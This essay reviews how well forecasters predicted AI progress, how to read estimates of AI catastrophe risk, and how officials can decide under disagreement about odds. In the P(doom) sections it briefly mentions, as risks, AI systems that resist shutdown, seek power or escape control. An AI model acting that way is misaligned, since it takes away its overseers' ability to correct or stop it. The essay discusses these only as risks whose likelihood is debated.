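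The researchers' median forecast of 2054 and the 5% forecast from summer 2026 are harder to excuse. One miss on a 5% forecast proves little on its own, but this one was in the same direction as the others.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd says he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was close to that midpoint. LEAP's experts seem to have expected a return to the old pace. AI's time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when their survey opened on 20 April 2026. To reach their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every 216 days, close to the long-run average of 210. Doubling every 131 days, as METR's newer tasks suggest, would give 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast.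 The 210-day and 131-day figures are for 50% success, so the comparison is rough. A compromise between the trends made sense in early 2025, but much less after another year of fast progress.

Todd also blames himself for assuming that progress would be linear. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling works only in the early stages, because a score can't exceed 100%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

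Some forecasters rejected outcomes that sounded too strange. LEAP panellists who gave the Millennium problems a low chance of being solved often wrote that a solution would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", which they thought current AI could not make. Todd expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

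The low forecasts also had a reasonable basis in the historical record. People had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, or 2% for the second half of 2026. Top forecasters gave 5%, more than twice that, so they did allow for AI, but not nearly enough.

The number of misses can exaggerate how wrong forecasters were, because many of the questions depended on the same thing. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But if faster AI progress was behind all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Similarly, the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they shared a single cause. The Millennium problems that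 AI helped to solve in autumn 2026 also probably amount to one surprise rather than several.

A shared cause is a weaker excuse when forecasters repeat the same error, because they can correct themselves after each year's results. Alexander writes that even the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

### Forecasts that were right or too early

Some people predicted AI test scores well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had found it through social media or the site's newsletter, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

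| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

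They also slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. About eight months later, Todd predicted a lower score for a date a year further away. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the test scores no better than the other forecasters. Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half of the actual revenue.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted no large change in economic growth or employment by now. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is large for two young companies, but it equals only about a third of 1% of the American economy. These correct predictions are weak evidence about the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050, though, because someone who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could also have predicted little change by now.

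Company leaders have often expected AI progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent predictions about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was also wrong to expect that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

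Todd judges the leaders' predictions more favourably. He thinks that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. His view is compatible with the ledger's results, because the ledger counts a prediction as false even if it comes true a few months late. The ledger also consists of the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

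It is too early to judge their largest claims. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and in May 2025 he said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years.

### Test scores and real work

Forecasts can underestimate AI's progress on tests while overestimating its progress on ordinary work. Naam compared particular models' test scores with their work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the time horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times longer than the horizon for real research work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. The curve in AI 2027 was more than 110 times too high for both. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test scores implied. He thinks tests mislead because their designers favour tasks that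 a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

Naam acknowledges several objections. His method of turning test scores into time horizons may not be the best. Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead of the other two companies. Some of the tasks that researchers give AI may be impossible.

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI system would have to complete about 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Its measured horizon would then be much shorter than on a test where every task has a solution. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not a slowdown since June unless researchers began to hand over harder or vaguer work, which they may well have done as the models improved.

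None of this rescues the people who predicted low test scores, since those forecasts were about the tests.

### Technology and politics

Technical forecasts may also have done better than political ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo anticipated step-by-step reasoning, was mostly right that chatbots would become agents, and came close on the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split between ideological groups, and AI that changed people's political views. Nardo says these mostly did not happen as predicted, and Kokotajlo has admitted to some of the misses. AI 2027 similarly predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, which did not happen.

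Nardo's examples come mainly from one forecaster, so they can't establish a general rule. The AI Digest survey provides a little support, since its participants predicted several test scores well but expected more public concern than there was. One plausible reason for the difference is that a forecaster can extend a trend in computing power, but has no similar trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whom the public will blame for lost jobs. Nardo thinks such questions will matter more and more to how AI turns out.

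### Forecasts on other subjects

Forecasts in general have a much better record than forecasts of AI. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, covering 12 subject areas and periods from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but forecasts in some very important areas were consistently too high or too low.

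A forecasting platform can be well calibrated overall and still make a large error on one subject. For example, it might give a 10% chance to each of 1,000 events, 100 about AI and 900 about other subjects. If 28% of the AI events and 8% of the others happen, the total is 100, which matches the forecasts. The platform then looks perfectly calibrated, even though the AI events happened nearly three times as often as it predicted.

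### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their forecasts with people's. When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it, the best models were only about as accurate as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

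The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company whose business is human superforecasting, objects to this comparison. It also points out that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, which the test did not allow. Questions taken from prediction markets have another problem. *The copier line* mentions a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so it may have been adjusting the market's forecasts rather than making its own.

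Metaculus avoids the frozen comparison by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the best AI systems against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
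| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he had changed his mind.

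Superforecasters also expected this too late. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* came closer with a simple extension of the trend. It predicted that AI would match the benchmark in November 2026, about four months later than it did.

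AI systems that make forecasts also seem to underestimate AI progress. Alexander says that they and the best human forecasters have done so every year, and both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. Too little evidence has been published to say which group does worse. AI systems that start from base rates and read human forecasts or market prices could easily pick up the same errors.

A forecast made by an AI about another subject can go wrong for the same reason. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, while a rival system said 8.8% and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. But the FutureSearch system described the goal as extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its figure may largely leave out futures in which AI speeds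 up medicine. If there were a 25% chance of such a future, and a 40% chance that colds would then halve, the total would be about 15%, even with only a 7% chance in all other futures. That is about twice the system's figure.

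## Is a number for the chance of AI catastrophe worth having?

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it, unlike a prediction about test scores, which forecasters can check within a year or two. AI researchers still make such predictions. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers were alarmed to learn that the people building AI give odds on extinction.

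Estimates of P(doom) cover almost the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who says any figure is a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### What each number refers to

Some of these people are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different events.

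| Who | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI goes "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| LEAP's median expert | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO, a set of AI forecasters | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
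| LEAP's median expert | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

Amodei's figure is the vaguest. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his P(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". The bad outcomes might include a lasting dictatorship or mass unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the same interview for a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades, which is much more specific than anything Axios reported.

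That post launched AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Every week, four leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations, and the institute publishes the median. At the launch, the four models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute trusts them mainly because AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench. But success in forecasting ordinary events is weak evidence of skill in forecasting very rare ones. The models can also find published human forecasts when they search, so their figures may not be independent of LEAP's.

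Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2050 multiplies the LEAP experts' figure by about seven and AIRO's by about 13. The definition can matter even more. LEAP's experts think the smaller harm in the last row is 31 times as likely by 2050 as the catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses another definition, under which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the report of the same study, reports that 272 experts consulted in late 2025 gave each of 18 AI risks, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. A journalist could therefore accurately report that experts put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, or that they put it at over 10%.

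Matching the definitions and dates brings the AIRO and LEAP estimates fairly close together, at 0.47% and 0.3% by 2030, and 6% and 2% by 2050. But it moves Hubinger's estimate further away. Extinction counts as a catastrophe under LEAP's definition because it would kill more than 10% of humanity, so Hubinger must put the chance of such a catastrophe at over 10% by 2036. If the LEAP experts' risk between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, their median is about 0.8% by 2036, so Hubinger's figure is at least 12 times as high.

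Part of that gap may come from different expectations about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that when experts in LEAP's May and June 2026 survey assumed rapid progress, their median estimate was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, or about 2% by 2036. Hubinger's estimate would still be more than four times as high. He might think that advanced AI is more likely to turn on people, or that people are less likely to stop it. According to GDN Online, he did not explain how AI would cause extinction, though he called the risk from existing models low.

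The 2022 tournament, where everyone answered the same question, also found a large gap. After months of paid debate, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the two groups had started at 6% and 0.5%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

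### How easily the numbers move

Small changes in how researchers ask the question can affect the answers far more than debate does. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. When they answered in percent, their median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The researchers then showed them eight or ten examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

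The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Format does affect how people read a risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that a 5% chance of death and a 1 in 20 chance create different impressions, and that some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. But the examples probably explain most of the result. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest figure that was left.

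Those people may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case "1 in 30 million" is weak evidence of what they believed. The 2% is not obviously better, since people who answer in percent seldom use figures far below 1%. Examples might improve accuracy. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one success, and as of that interview, in 2024, the institute had not tried the exercise on superforecasters or experts.

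People also disagree about which numbers are low. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an AI optimist and put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%".

One evening's discussion can change people's answers too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of attendees at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation that covered counterarguments, and audience questions. Attendees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their median answer was 50% before the event and 70% after it.

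That rise exaggerates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to the next range, 60–80%. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People new to the subject changed their answers the most.

| How much people already knew about the subject | Number of people | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
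|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares, who gave the talk, is an author of both the book and the study.

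The shift is not a fault in itself, since people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. But nobody has tested whether a sceptic's talk would have moved the same newcomers 12 points the other way. If it would have, their numbers mostly reflect the last speaker they heard.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind people forecasting extinction as research. Their objection is about legitimacy. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it makes people who benefit from those models worse off, and it owes them a reason they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might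 supply one.

The forecaster could point to similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and choosing a different group of drivers might change their estimate by about 20%. For AI-caused extinction, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, or lose control of it.

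A tested theory could take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

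That leaves the forecaster's track record, which barely reflects overestimates of very unlikely events. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds, on average, only about 0.0001 (0.01²) to their Brier score, too little to notice among ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

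The figure of a trillion questions depends on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. About 800 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. AI systems could answer that many, so skill with rare events is easier to test than the thought experiment suggests. But someone who is good at forecasting floods and bank failures may not be good at forecasting human extinction.

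Researchers have no outcome to score these forecasts against, so they have tried rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while those who were worst put it at 32%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method works here, because it assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future forecasters could also just copy them.

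They suspect the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Karger describes selection in both directions. Three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, while the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risk to take part.

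### Very low numbers need support too

The same objections apply to people who are sure that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then

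0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000,

a thousand times the calculated figure. Ord and his co-authors used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. For AI, where the arguments are far less secure than in physics, someone would need extraordinary confidence in their own reasoning to justify one in a billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters have to allow for such mistakes, but say that if they do, the final figure has to be a guess, because forecasters can't use a model to calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong.

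### What listeners hear

The economics writer Tim Harford raises a more practical doubt in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He says that people often make predictions for small talk, attention or reputation rather than to help anyone decide something, and he questions whether swapping P(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI. He compares swapping these figures to the work of the computer planners who forecast total demand correctly but missed the move to small machines. Similarly, a minister who hears that the chance of doom is 10% still doesn't know whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about AI systems that resist being shut down, and the two call for different precautions.

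The reaction to Hubinger's post supports him. Axios reports that many people saw it as either a public relations blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Axios adds that "10%" can mean enormous uncertainty to people inside an AI company, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders are taking the number literally. A researcher who says 10% to mean "I have no idea" is misusing it, much like people who say "fifty-fifty" when they are unsure.

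### Why some people still want a number

One reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that rejects it purely on cost is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. It might be right, but if it never states the figure, nobody can challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. People who reject numbers therefore still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is, but that is no reason to trust any particular number.

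They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked why governments should not also check that their policies would help if the risk were high.

Numbers can also help people find out what they disagree about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives a more than 10% chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070, though he thinks "permanent human disempowerment" has a clearer meaning than "existential catastrophe". He says he uses numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" make productive disagreement harder. LEAP's median expert gives AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Two people who accept both figures may still give different overall chances because they expect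 different speeds, like Maya and Omar in the unemployment example.

A single unconditional figure also hides assumptions about how people will respond to the danger, which matter to governments. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so a forecast of an impact that allows for this might be close to zero, even though deflecting the asteroid would still be necessary. A low forecast for AI could likewise depend on expected safety work. An official deciding whether to fund that work needs two forecasts, one with the funding and one without.

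Forecasts of smaller harms may offer a partial test. AIRO includes forecasts of deaths and damage from cyberattacks, epidemics and misbehaving AI systems, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Together these imply roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Harford likes this approach because people can observe such losses and might learn from them about larger ones.

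Testing forecasts of smaller AI harms is more informative about catastrophe forecasts if a catastrophe would be a larger version of the same thing. Small asteroids are good evidence about large ones because the same physics governs both. A record of AI-assisted cyberattacks may be good evidence about a much worse cyberattack but poor evidence about a superintelligent system that escapes control. Karger also found that people with very different views about extinction often made similar short-term forecasts, so the results may not show whom to believe. The tests are still worthwhile because they can expose forecasters who are badly wrong about AI accidents in general.

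Ajeya Cotra takes the risk of extinction seriously but partly sides with the critics. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because strict rules protect everyone from bias. She thinks that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to adopt vaccine bans and other crackpot policies than careful AI regulation. But strict standards also delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed.

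Cotra fears that AI won't allow that much time. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial which suggested that AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. She still hopes that experiments and successful predictions will produce enough agreement to justify serious technical standards in time. Her position supports using P(doom) as a reason to do research quickly, but not as the basis for a law.

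### A range instead of a number

Someone who finds 1% too exact and "nobody knows" too empty could give a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. An official might say that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is between 0.3% and 3%, and refuse to say which figures in that range are more likely. If she did weight them, they would average out to a single number. Giving equal weight to the two ends, for example, yields 1.65%.

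Narayanan and Kapoor note that people's real beliefs about AI risk tend to be wide ranges, and that scoring rules push forecasters to report the average. That average can mislead readers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the right figure is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 10%. The average is about 1%, although she thinks the right figure is very likely a hundred times lower. A reader who sees only the 1% would not guess that it comes almost entirely from a possibility she considers unlikely.

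A range can be enough to make a decision. Karger suggests checking whether a conclusion holds at both a 0.3% and a 3% risk. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and a safety measure would cut its chance by a tenth. The measure would prevent an expected $30 billion of damage at the lower risk and $300 billion at the higher one, so if it cost less than $30 billion, its expected benefit would exceed its cost at either risk.

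| Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit of the measure | If it costs $20 billion | If it costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $30 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1% | $100 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 3% | $300 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

The official can approve the measure at $20 billion without settling on a probability. At $50 billion, her range doesn't settle the decision. She could use the worst figure in it, but then her decision would depend entirely on the most pessimistic estimate she is willing to consider. If she widened the range to 10%, she would have to approve measures that cost up to $1 trillion. She could instead say that both choices are reasonable, which is honest but doesn't tell her what to do. She also has to justify the ends of the range. Someone who can't justify 1% may find it just as hard to explain why the range stops at 0.3% and not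 at 0.1%.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty in 2010. Suppose the official thinks the chance of a major AI accident by 2035 is between 20% and 60%. One bet wins her $12 if the accident happens and loses her $10 if it doesn't. The other wins her $12 if it doesn't happen and loses her $10 if it does. Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she may turn both down, even though taking both would gain her $2 whatever happened. Someone with a single probability would always want at least one of the bets. To avoid the mistake, the official has to consider the bets together, and a government would have to do the same with all the safety measures it might fund.

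## How can people act when they disagree about the odds?

Suppose one official thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the country's hospitals in the next ten years, and another thinks the chance is 60%. They can act without settling their disagreement if both figures lead to the same decision.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the attack would do $100 billion of damage, and backup systems that cost $1 billion would halve its probability. If the probability without backups is *p*, the backups prevent an expected *p* × $50 billion of damage. This exceeds their cost whenever *p* is above 2%, the break-even probability. Both officials' estimates are above 2%, so both should pay for the backups.

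Their disagreement matters if they could instead rebuild the hospitals' networks for $10 billion, which would cut the chance of an attack by 90%.

| Measure | Expected benefit minus cost, at 5% | Expected benefit minus cost, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | $1.5 billion | $29 billion |
| Rebuilt networks | −$5.5 billion | $44 billion |

Now the first official should choose the backups and the second should choose the rebuild. The two measures are equally good at 22.5%, so the officials only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that figure. Someone who puts the chance at 15% should also choose the backups, even though the rebuild would be better than doing nothing whenever the chance is above 11%.

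The officials may also disagree about how well a measure works. If the backups cut the chance of an attack by only a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and the first official should refuse to pay.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers at RAND used a similar calculation in a real dispute. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress promised to pay part of the insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the promise, and nobody knew whether renewal would save taxpayers money. The researchers ran a computer model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses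 that a future Congress would pay for anyway.

The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners, and concluded that the promise would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption about Congress would have reversed their conclusion. Members could therefore ask whether Congress would really pay uninsured owners nothing after an attack about twice as costly as the one in 2001. Congress renewed the promise. Lempert and his co-authors think the analysis contributed significantly, though they are describing RAND's own work and Congress might have renewed the promise anyway.

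### Testing plans against many futures

Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how their actions would affect the outcome. Lempert and Popper began to develop a method for such cases, which they call robust decision making, at RAND in the early 1990s. Between them, they were working on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets.

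In robust decision making, planners start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas planners usually make a forecast and choose the plan that suits it. First, the people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Everyone then compares the options, revises them and repeats the test.

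A water agency in southern California tried this on its 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030 and counted it as a failure if costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The most important cause was a combination of rainfall dropping by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching underground reserves dropping by at least 3%, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. If any one of the three was missing, the plan usually did reasonably well.

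The analysts then tried a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency check supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This plan failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose a version that added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, and that version failed in 25. Lempert and his co-authors report that even residents who doubted climate change accepted the plan. These figures come from a model, so they can't show how the plan will perform in practice.

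The invented college that trains bookkeepers could do a small version of this by hand. It starts with two plans, which are to keep its two-year bookkeeping course or to replace it with a course in how to check accounts that AI has prepared. The table shows how many graduates out of 100 would find suitable work. The figures in brackets are each plan's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.

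| Plan | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old course | 90 (0) | 60 (10) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Replace it | 50 (40) | 70 (0) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Teach a shared first year, then let students choose | 80 (10) | 65 (5) | 50 (10) | 10 |

The old course does very badly if progress is rapid, and its replacement does badly if progress is slow. Once the staff see this, they design the third plan, in which every student spends a year on basic accounting and then chooses one of the two subjects. In each of the three futures, this plan does only a little worse than the best plan for that future.

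The staff can also work out what someone would have to believe to reject the third plan. If moderate and rapid progress are equally likely, the third plan has the best average result whenever the chance of slow progress is between 20% and 69%. Two people who put that chance at 30% and 60% can therefore agree on the third plan, but someone who says 80% should want to keep the old course.

### Do the probabilities come back in?

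People can mistake the share of futures in which a plan fails for its probability of failure. That share depends on how many dry futures the analysts included, so a plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures does not necessarily have a 60% chance of failure. The list of conditions that lead to failure is more reliable than the count. Two engineers who disagree about future rainfall can both accept that the plan is in trouble if all three conditions occur together. They still have to decide whether that combination is likely enough to be worth paying to avoid, but that question is much narrower than what the climate will be like in 2030. The test also cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in futures the analysts did not think to include.

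A far-fetched future can also change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose someone at the college imagines a law that lets only people with two years of bookkeeping training sign company accounts. In that future, all 100 graduates of the old course find work, compared with 40 under the shared plan and 20 under the replacement. The maximum regrets are now 50 for the old course, 60 for the shared plan and 80 for the replacement, so the old course looks best. It would look best even if everyone gave the law only a 1% chance, which would change each plan's average result by less than one graduate.

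The staff could leave out any future that everyone considers too unlikely to matter. They could also choose a plan with low regret in most futures over the one with the smallest regret in the worst case. Both methods require rough judgements of probability, but people who can't agree whether rapid progress has a 20% or a 40% chance may still agree that the law is very unlikely.

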